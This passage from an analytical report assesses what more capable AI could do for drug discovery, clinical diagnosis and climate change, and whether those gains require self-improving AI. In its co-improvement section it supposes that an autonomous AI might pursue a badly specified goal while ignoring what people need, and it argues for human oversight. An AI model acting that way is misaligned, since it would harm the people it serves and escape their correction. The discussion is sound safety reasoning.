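A second system, Robin, also analyses laboratory results, which lets it use one experiment to plan the next. Its *Nature* paper appeared alongside Co-Scientist's, and Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that tests on cells supported a drug it suggested for an eye disease. Stanford researchers built an assistant called Biomni because they saw biomedical discovery getting slower and more expensive even as data and tools multiplied, according to Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*.

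None of these systems yet routinely runs the whole research cycle by itself. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. A computer can check thousands of candidate answers in mathematics at almost no cost, but each test in biology is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. An AI working in biology therefore has to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback.

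Slow results weaken the analogy between AI research and medicine. The Anthropic agents that studied how a weak model can teach a strong one may have made up for limited research judgment by running many quick experiments, but an agent looking for an Alzheimer's drug may wait years for one result. Skill at AI research could still help agents plan and interpret medical experiments.

### Rentosertib

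Rentosertib, developed by Insilico Medicine, has gone further in testing than any other drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that no existing drug reverses. It blocks a protein called TNIK, which one of the lead investigators says nobody had linked to fibrosis before.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a compound ready for preclinical development. A review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, puts the usual time at three to five years. The saving is plausible, but the 18 months is the industry's own figure, according to another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*.

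Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested the drug in 71 patients for 12 weeks. They randomly assigned patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. On the highest single dose, 15 of 18 patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 12 of 17 on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

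The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest single dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). A change of about 80 ml is needed to make a difference to patients, so the average gain would be worthwhile if it is real.

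The two intervals overlap a great deal. A rough calculation from them gives a difference between the groups of 119 ml, with an interval from about −10 to +250 ml, so the trial does not rule out that the drug has no effect on lung capacity. Because the trial tested three dosing schedules, one may also look best by chance. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) also reports that the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive.

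Good results in a trial of this size are not unusual either. Taladegib, another candidate for the same disease, also seemed to help in a 12-week trial with 41 patients, as MIMS's *Hedgehog pathway inhibitor looks good for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) reports. Both drugs may work, but many that look good at this stage later fail.

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial should settle whether the drug works. The first patient took the drug in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry. The trial will therefore take about three years, twice as long as it took to get from target to compound. Insilico accepts in its own account, *AI Meets IPF* (Springer Nature Communities), that faster discovery is worth nothing if trials can't show that the drugs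 work.

### Other AI-designed drugs

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. One of the trials, with 1,108 participants, also showed that zasocitinib worked better than apremilast, an existing pill, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. More than 90% of patients who responded still had the benefit at week 60, AJMC (2026) reports. The FDA expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

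These results are much stronger than rentosertib's, but AI had less to do with them. Nimbus found the compound by combining physics-based simulations with machine learning, and the compound's target was already well known. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". There is no agreed rule for how much AI has to contribute before a drug counts as AI-discovered. An approval in 2027 would mainly show that computers can help design a good molecule for a known target.

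The distinction may explain the record so far. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, but the advantage may not last in later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and a well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a perfect molecule will fail if the target is wrong. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got past an early trial.

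If AI's advantage is confined to phase 1, it would raise the number of successful drugs per hundred only from six to perhaps eight. The larger gains would come from choosing better targets. Rentosertib is a more direct test of whether AI can do that than zasocitinib, though a single drug would be weak evidence either way.

### Can AI speed up the trials?

Recruiting patients is one of the hardest delays to shorten. Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma and is now testing it in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. The first patient received it in January 2026, and full enrolment will take until the first half of 2028, even though asthma is a common disease. The 47 centres in the rentosertib trial need only about seven patients each, but they must have a rare disease and be willing to risk a year on a placebo.

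AI could search medical records for suitable patients and help choose better sites for clinical trials, but the number of people with a disease would still limit how many drugs can be tested at the same time. If self-improving AI produced hundreds of good drug candidates for pulmonary fibrosis at once, their trials would all compete for the same patients.

Amodei's reply is that better drugs need smaller trials. He blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, such as the average cancer drug, which extends life by a few months and has serious side effects. The statistics support him. A common rule of thumb for the size of a trial is:

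patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread between patients / effect of the drug)²

The intervals in the rentosertib trial imply a spread of about 190 ml between patients. With that spread, a trial would need about 40 patients per group to detect an effect of 120 ml, and about 160 per group to detect an effect of 60 ml. Doubling a drug's effect therefore cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter.

The formula leaves out safety, which limits how small a trial can be. A side effect that appears in none of 300 trial patients could still affect one patient in a hundred. A drug for millions of people needs a larger trial, however well it works.

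Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which won approval in nine months and, he thinks, could have won it in about two. They show that regulators can move quickly when a product works well. But the disease was also spreading fast, so researchers could see within months who caught it. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease might need ten years to show an effect, even if it prevents every case.

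Biomarkers could shorten that wait. A biomarker is something measurable, such as a protein in the blood, that shows early on how a disease will develop. Amodei thinks a reliable biomarker of ageing may be the most important thing missing from research on longer life, because researchers can't wait decades for the result of each trial.

But a drug can improve a biomarker without helping the patient. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. A large US trial then found that patients on the drugs were more likely to die. To know that a biomarker is reliable, researchers have to compare it with what eventually happens to patients, which takes at least one long study. Later trials can then use it.

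Simulation has the same difficulty. An accurate model of the human body could reject many bad drugs before anybody took them, and this might raise the phase 2 success rate more than anything else. But researchers would have to test the model against results in people, and biology lacks the data it needs most, on how diseases begin and respond to new kinds of drug. Amodei treats simulations as a further possibility, and his forecast doesn't depend on them.

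Better trial design is the most certain gain because much of it already exists. In the rentosertib trial, three dosing groups of 18 shared one placebo group of 17. Three separate trials would have needed 105 patients instead of 71. Trials that test several companies' drugs together can need fewer patients for the same reason. Reforms like this, and the removal of unnecessary paperwork, depend more on agreement between companies and regulators than on intelligence, so people could adopt them without waiting for better AI.

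Together, the replies make it plausible that the later stages could take well under seven years for drugs with large, quick effects. They are much less convincing for slow diseases and for drugs that people take for decades. Biological discovery could speed up tenfold, but cures would arrive ten times faster only if nearly every later stage improved as well.

### Diagnosis

AI can also help patients without any new drug by diagnosing them sooner. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that starts with a little information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers come in. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

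The cases were simulations based on real patients, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and online references | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, a smaller gap than on the complex cases. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

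Part of this comes from the harness. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model alone was right in 78.6% of cases and ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. With Microsoft's harness around a language model, the figures were 79.9% and $2,397. The harness mainly led the system to order fewer or cheaper tests, with about the same accuracy.

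The scores make the comparison with physicians look fairer than it is. The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult and unusual, and a general physician would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. Microsoft tested individual physicians rather than teams of specialists. Microsoft AI announced the study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which overstates what a test on simulated patients can show.

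In April 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients from three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, but noted that the model gave a second opinion rather than making decisions about patients in real time.

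Models are weaker at an earlier step, listing everything a patient might have. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the alternatives. Doctors use that list to decide what to test for, so a dangerous disease missing from it may go untreated for days.

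The benefit of a correct diagnosis also depends on what doctors can do next. Diagnosing an infection a day earlier can save a patient's life if antibiotics can cure it, while an earlier diagnosis of pulmonary fibrosis mostly lets patients start sooner on drugs that slow the decline. Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. Finding out whether patients live longer or recover sooner would require a trial that randomly assigns them to care with or without the system.

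## What much more capable AI could do about climate change

Engineers already know how to cut a large part of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. More capable AI could still help a great deal, mainly by making clean technology cheaper and inventing what is missing. It would help less with building power lines, paying for them and getting governments to agree. The main estimates of the emissions AI could prevent are several times larger than the emissions of all the world's data centres. But these estimates describe scenarios in which people use AI tools far more widely than they do now, and they mostly cover existing AI.

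### Missing knowledge and missing construction

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, thinks global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. The world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, as Evans (2026) reports in the climate publication Carbon Brief. Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, wrote in the foreword to its *World Energy Outlook* (2025) that the options for cutting emissions substantially are "well understood and, in many cases, cost effective".

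*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. (Net zero is the point at which people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit.) Most of these technologies already work, and the remaining problem is to make them cheap and reliable. More capable AI should help with that, although engineers also learn a lot from building full-size plants and seeing what goes wrong.

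| Part of the problem | What is missing | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Storing electricity for days or weeks | A much cheaper battery or other store | Propose materials and designs |
| Fusion power | A reactor that produces electricity at a competitive price | Control the reactor and test designs in simulation |
| Removing carbon dioxide from the air | A cheap process, and somebody to pay for it | Find materials that capture the gas with less energy |
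| Weather and climate forecasts | Accuracy, especially for local extremes | Learn patterns from past weather |
| Solar and wind farms | Sites, permits and grid connections | Plan grids and predict output |
| Clean power in poorer countries | Affordable loans | Judge the risk of each project better |
| International rules | Agreement on who does what and who pays | Compare the effects of past policies |

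In the last three rows, the technology exists but something else is in short supply. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. They suggest AI could pool data on how earlier projects turned out, so that lenders no longer charge extra just because they know too little. This could make loans cheaper if lenders agree to share the data, but some of the risks they worry about, such as a change of government, are real.

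Recent events suggest that the motive to build can matter more than new inventions. In November 2026 the UN climate talks in Turkey failed to adopt a goal of 35% electrification by 2035. Yet Birol told Evans that the Hormuz crisis, which the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history, is "turbocharging" electrification, because many countries now see it as a way to secure their energy supply. China's emissions fell in 2025, helped by a surge in renewables, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*, and neither that fall nor the faster electrification needed a scientific breakthrough in the year it happened.

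### Fusion, new materials and weather forecasts

A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei, which releases energy without emitting carbon dioxide. In a common design, magnets hold the fuel in place as a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. The plasma can become unstable within thousandths of a second, so AI is well suited to controlling it. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained a neural network in simulation, then used it to control the magnets of a real research reactor. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a reactor called SPARC in Massachusetts. Google DeepMind's simulator lets Commonwealth test ways of running SPARC before the machine first operates.

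SPARC is an experiment and will not supply electricity. In 2025 the company planned a first power station of about 400 megawatts for the early 2030s. If it ran 90% of the time, it would produce:

0.4 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 3,150 GWh, or about 3.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year

The world would need more than 300 such stations to supply the 1,000 TWh that data centres alone may use in 2030. Better plasma control removes one obstacle to fusion, but a power station also needs a supply of fuel and walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, and its electricity must compete with solar power on price. This research may matter a great deal after 2040, but will hardly reduce emissions before 2035.

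In materials science, AI produces candidates much faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's GNoME identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times the number known before. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in January 2025, instead starts with the property a researcher wants and proposes crystals to match. A laboratory in Shenzhen made one crystal designed for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169, about 15% less.

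A prediction that close is useful, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt has since argued that the material was already known and was in the model's training data. If so, the prediction is a poor test of whether the model can discover new materials. Stiffness is also easier to check than the qualities of a good battery material, which has to keep its capacity through thousands of charges, be safe, and use cheap ingredients that a factory can handle. The IEA says new energy technologies often take decades to get from the laboratory to the market. AI could cut years from the search and testing, but investors would still want to see one factory work before paying for more.

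AI has got furthest into daily use in weather forecasting. Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The AI model learned from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. The centre reported that it beat the physics-based model by up to 20% on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Automated AI research can already contribute here, since Weco AI's evolved research agent improved the core of a weather-forecasting model, though on a single task.

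Accurate forecasts of wind and sunshine reduce emissions if they let grid operators keep fewer gas plants on standby. They can eliminate only the emissions from gas that operators burn because of bad forecasts. Many of the benefits of forecasting are unrelated to emissions. Google's flood model, for example, issues warnings up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries, which can save lives.

### What Stern and colleagues estimated

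The best-known estimate, by Stern and colleagues, is that AI could cut emissions from power, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. These sectors produce about half of the world's emissions. Carbon dioxide equivalent is a unit that converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

For each clean product, they rated three conditions on a scale from −2 to 2: whether people can afford it, whether they like it and whether they can get it. A weighted sum gives a single score:

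score = w₁ × affordability + w₂ × attractiveness + w₃ × accessibility

An imaginary plant-based cheese might be rated on price, taste and availability, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it is expensive (−1), tastes poor (−1) and is easy to find (1), it scores −0.6. If AI helps find a protein that raises the taste rating to 1, the score rises to 0. Stern and colleagues then turned each score into a market share, using curves based on how similar products had spread. The saving from AI is the difference between the market shares with and without it. The result therefore depends on how much they assumed AI would improve each rating by 2035, which nobody can yet measure.

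| Sector | Assumed effect of AI | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more electricity for their size | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins taste better and, in the highest case, cost no more than animal products | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared rides, cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers | 0.5 to 0.6 |

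Food accounts for nearly all of the difference between the low and high totals, and for more than half of the high total. In the highest case, alternative proteins take 27% to 50% of the market in 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI. That would be an extraordinary change in diets within nine years. The paper's stated scope is AI in its current form, but this case also relies on discoveries about taste and cost that nobody has made.

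The 20% for power also looks optimistic. A wind farm's output depends mostly on the wind, and if a grid wastes 5% of its wind power, perfect scheduling can recover only that 5%. Google DeepMind reported a 20% gain from better wind forecasts, but the gain was in the value of the electricity, not the amount generated. Electricity is worth more when a seller can promise it in advance. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have little effect on how many solar and wind farms people build, because these are already cheap and attractive.

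The estimate leaves out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or more convenient. It also leaves out the rest of the economy and any better AI that might arrive before 2035, which could make it too low. The underlying data are not public, so outsiders cannot easily try other assumptions.

### What the IEA estimated

The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives a smaller figure, 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, for wide use of existing AI in industry, transport and buildings. The estimate is based on uses that companies have already tried. Better control of heating and cooling can save about 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's. In cement-making, a better fuel mix can improve energy efficiency by more than 2%. The estimate excludes breakthroughs that AI might bring.

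The agency warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure such wide use, and that without it the total effect could be marginal. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that energy companies in a 2026 survey named the lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. More capable AI could help fill this skills gap, a benefit that neither estimate counts. If an agent can set up a building's control system by itself, the owner no longer has to find an engineer who knows how. But the agent would still need sensors and access to data, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

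IEA staff estimate in RiEnergia that AI could cut emissions in 2035 by around 5%. They consider this far more than data centres will add, but not nearly enough to meet climate goals.

Economic growth could offset some of the energy that AI saves. The IEA's 2026 analysis finds that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, but that growth driven by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. Self-improving AI that made the economy grow much faster might raise demand by more. The effect on emissions would depend on where the energy came from. The agency expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

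### How good the evidence is

*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined the evidence cited for 154 claims like these from eight sources, including the IEA, Stern and colleagues, Microsoft and Google. Joshi is a clean-energy analyst who was writing for campaign groups. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic papers, while 29% cited companies' own publications and 36% cited nothing.

One example is a Google tool that maps how much sun each roof gets. Google's 2025 environmental report linked the tool to 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions in 2024 and estimated that running it emitted about 1,000 tonnes. The 6 million tonnes included savings from all the solar panels the tool had helped with, but many owners would have installed panels anyway, so the tool deserves credit for only part of the savings. Google also repeated for years that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10%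 by 2030. Joshi traced that figure to a consulting firm's blog post about its experience with clients.

Joshi counted claims rather than the tonnes of emissions each use would save, so a few well-supported uses could still produce most of the savings. He also did not assess the models used to estimate the totals. His finding is a good reason to distrust long lists of case studies, but it doesn't show that the IEA's figure of 1.4 billion tonnes is wrong.

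His other main finding is that 97% of the claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as programs that predict wind or read satellite images. Only four concerned general chatbots, which account for much more of the growth in electricity use. David Rolnick, a co-founder of the nonprofit Climate Change AI, concludes that people can have the helpful programs without the energy-hungry chatbots.

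This objection is strong against companies that use wind forecasting to justify data centres for chatbots. It is weaker against the case for automated research, because a general agent can build and improve the specialized programs. But nobody has yet measured a fall in emissions caused by such an agent's work.

### Electricity and emissions of data centres

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, and Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency now projects about 1,000 TWh in 2030. To convert this into emissions, one has to assume how much carbon dioxide each kilowatt-hour causes. The IEA's own figures imply a value. Consumption grew by 17% in 2025, so it was about 415 TWh in 2024, when the agency put data centres' emissions at around 180 million tonnes. That is about 430 grams per kilowatt-hour. At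 that intensity:

2025: 485 TWh × 430 g/kWh ≈ 210 million tonnes

2030: 1,000 TWh × 430 g/kWh = 430 million tonnes

The second figure assumes that electricity gets no cleaner. If emissions instead rise by 70% from 210 million tonnes, as the IEA projects, they reach about 355 million.

| Item | Million tonnes a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 210 | Calculated from estimated electricity use |
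| Data centres, 2030 | 355 to 430 | Projection |
| IEA's savings, 2035 | 1,400 | Scenario with wide adoption of existing AI |
| Stern and colleagues' savings, 2035 | 3,200 to 5,400 | Scenario for three sectors |

The emissions in the first row have already happened, while the savings in the last two rows are only hoped for. Achieving about 31% of the savings in the IEA's figure, or 430 million tonnes, would be enough to offset the emissions from all data centres.

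The comparison overstates AI's emissions in one respect, because data centres also store files and stream films. Joshi cites an estimate that AI caused between 33 and 80 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. But the calculation leaves out the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings. Emissions also depend on where data centres are. Kitson reports that in 2030 natural gas is likely to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centres, and coal nearly half in China, while renewables may supply around 70% in the European Union.

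Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple chatbot. The agency thinks demand could exceed its central projection after 2030 if shortages of chips and grid equipment ease. A laboratory running huge numbers of automated researchers would add to demand long before any of their inventions cut emissions.

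### Would abundance make the hard choices unnecessary?

Some optimists think these sums miss the point, because sufficiently advanced technology would make clean energy so cheap that nobody would have to give anything up. Clune hopes superintelligence will provide the resources people need without further damaging the planet. Dario Amodei expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat.

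Governments argued for decades about limits on fossil fuels, and cheap solar panels then made part of the argument unnecessary. If AI made energy storage and low-carbon steel and cement similarly cheap, many countries would cut emissions out of self-interest.

But a new technology that is cheaper than a new fossil-fuel plant may still be too expensive to replace an existing one. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 is for fuel and operation. A country that needs a new plant would save money by building a clean one that costs $50. The owner of an existing coal plant, though, has already paid to build it and would save only $30 by closing it. For the switch to make financial sense, clean power would have to cost less than $30, or a government would have to intervene.

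Replacing those plants also takes time, and carbon dioxide accumulates. The UN's climate panel estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C of warming. Burning fuel now releases about 35 billion tonnes a year. If the world replaced all fossil fuels at a steady pace over 20 years, it would emit another 350 billion tonnes and warm by about 0.16°C. Waiting ten years for a better technology before starting would add the same amount of emissions and warming again. Waiting makes sense only if the new technology is so much easier to build that it prevents more warming than the delay adds. Robots might speed up construction, but new plants would still need land and permits.

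Carbon removal could undo some of the damage later. In the IEA's scenario for returning to 1.5°C by 2100, warming first reaches 1.7°C. Reversing that 0.2°C would mean removing roughly 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 11 billion a year for 40 years. Physics requires at least 120 kilowatt-hours to separate a tonne from ordinary air, so even a perfect machine would need about 1,300 TWh a year, more than all data centres are projected to use in 2030. Current machines need at least ten times as much. AI could bring that figure closer to the physical minimum, but not below it.

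Somebody would also have to pay for the removal, since the removed gas has little value to a buyer. At $100 a tonne, removing 11 billion tonnes would cost $1.1 trillion a year, about 1% of the world economy. Optimists reasonably reply that if AI halved the cost and doubled the economy, the share would fall to about a quarter of 1%, which is much easier to agree on. Governments would still have to decide how to divide the bill, and each would gain by letting the others pay.

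## Whether the benefits depend on self-improving AI

Curing diseases and cutting emissions probably don't require AI that improves itself, but without it some of the gains could come years later. People built AlphaFold, the best-known AI system in science, before AI agents could help them. People still directed the development of the models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026. Neither case proves that AI developed this way would produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

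Without full recursion, people could still build specialized tools for particular problems, make wider use of existing models, or keep developing better ones with a great deal of help from AI, as laboratories already do. The fifth premise of the argument for self-improving AI holds only if these approaches would fail or take much longer.

### AlphaFold and other specialized tools

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which appeared in late 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of molecules in the chain, with accuracy close to that of experiments.

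Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that more than 3 million researchers have used the free database of AlphaFold's predictions. They also cite an outside analysis in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked at the whole field and found that the number of structures solved by experiment had hardly changed. Many scientists now use a prediction as the starting point for an experiment, not as a substitute for one. Both findings could be true. Hill and Stein cite research showing that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so its users may already have been more productive than their colleagues.

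To measure AlphaFold's effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose shape scientists already knew with those for which AlphaFold provided the first good model. The number of basic research papers on the second group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the first. Scientists might otherwise have done some of that work on proteins in the first group, so the total may have grown less.

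Early drug research showed no similar rise in the first three years. The data are noisy and leave out drug companies' unpublished experiments, but they suggest that a protein's shape was only one of several things researchers lacked. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, estimates it made structural biology about 5% to 10% more efficient.

AlphaFold's successors are more useful for designing drugs. Isomorphic Labs, a company founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, said in February 2026 that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how drug-like molecules fit into proteins. In November the company raised $5 billion and reported good preclinical results (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), but its first drugs had not yet reached clinical trials.

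AlphaFold is strong evidence that people can build a tool that solves a fifty-year-old scientific problem without automating AI research. But its developers had unusually good data for training and testing it. Experimenters had spent decades collecting the protein structures it learned from, and a regular competition scored predictions against new ones. Nobody has a comparable collection of data on how Alzheimer's disease begins. A self-improving AI would lack that data too, though it might be better at working out which measurements to make.

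Building a specialized tool also takes a team of experts, so most problems never get one. Automated AI research could make such tools much cheaper. An agent doesn't have to improve itself to build an AI system such as a good model of battery materials.

### Wider use of existing models

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect major changes in the world even if AI stopped improving. Its main example is Project Glasswing, in which Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. The model found them so quickly that the main difficulty in cyber defence became fixing them in time.

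Anthropic also writes that a firm of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee directs many agents. Its own evidence doesn't support a tenfold gain. Its research staff estimated their gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, and the company thought the true figure was lower. Most firms also know far less about using AI than Anthropic does.

There is better evidence that existing models could do more in medicine and energy. Microsoft's diagnostic system already beats general physicians on difficult simulated cases, and the International Energy Agency estimates that wide use of current AI could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year. In both cases the next steps are trials, training and access to data, which would be needed even with a better model.

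Anthropic considers a freeze unlikely because every capability it can measure is still rising. It also describes a future in which AI does most of the work of AI development but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. It suggests that 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. These figures are guesses from a company that expects recursive self-improvement to be possible, but they would mean enormous gains while people still direct the research.

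### Research by people and AI together

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta propose pursuing that future deliberately through "co-improvement", in which developers train AI specifically to do research with people, and the people get better at research too. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that this would be faster and safer than trying to remove people from AI research as soon as possible.

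Past breakthroughs in AI usually needed a new method and new data together, and researchers hit many dead ends before finding the right combination. Weston and Foerster expect a person and an AI working together to find the next combination sooner than either would alone, because people and AI are currently good at different things.

They anticipate the objection that laboratories already work this way. They reply that models got good at coding because developers worked hard on it, whereas skill at collaboration has mostly been a by-product. They want tests of how well a model helps a person choose a problem, plan an experiment or analyse a failure, and then training to raise the scores. The aim is better research rather than more automatically written papers.

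Weston and Foerster argue that involving people in every step is safer because it gives them more chances to notice that the research is going wrong. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" in a way that ignores what people need. The two also hope that joint work between people and AI could produce AI good enough at theory to help prove that a system is safe.

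The paper is a position statement and reports no experiments. The best evidence for its claim about speed comes from Anthropic's agents that studied how a weak model can teach a strong one. People helped these agents by giving them vague starting points but held them back by prescribing steps.

People's role in the research may also shrink. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Once a person's contribution to a decision is worth less than the time it takes, a laboratory that keeps people involved will be slower. It may still accept the delay for safety, but then it can't claim to be taking the fastest route.

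Co-improvement is also only a partial alternative to self-improving AI. If it succeeds, Weston and Foerster expect it to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. They disagree with advocates of full automation mainly about how to get there and how much people should understand and decide along the way.

### Mathematics as a test case

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the much more famous Navier–Stokes problem in September and released hundreds of further results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

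The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers confirmed that the code proved the right statement, then ran the proof through several independent checkers.

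*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. This supports Weston and Foerster's view that a person and an AI can do more together, though it is only one case and nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof alone a few months later.

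People still set the research priorities at Anthropic and OpenAI when these results appeared, so solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics did not require fully self-improving AI. But AI did help develop the models. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic's pace of improvement since October 2025 has been about twice its earlier pace, and would have been only about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help.

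These figures give a rough idea of what partial automation was worth. In the 13 months from October 2025 to November 2026, a doubled pace would produce 26 months of progress at the old rate. Without AI's help, the same progress would have taken:

26 / 1.2 ≈ 22 months

On this estimate, AI's help brought the proof forward by about nine months. That is probably too much, because METR's guess is for the autumn of 2026 and AI helped less a year earlier. The estimate also assumes that a better model was the only thing needed for the proof. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had found a new result about the zeta function but could not prove the hypothesis. By November there was a proof, but Alpöge's guidance and a related result that OpenAI announced in October may have mattered as much as any improvement in Claude.

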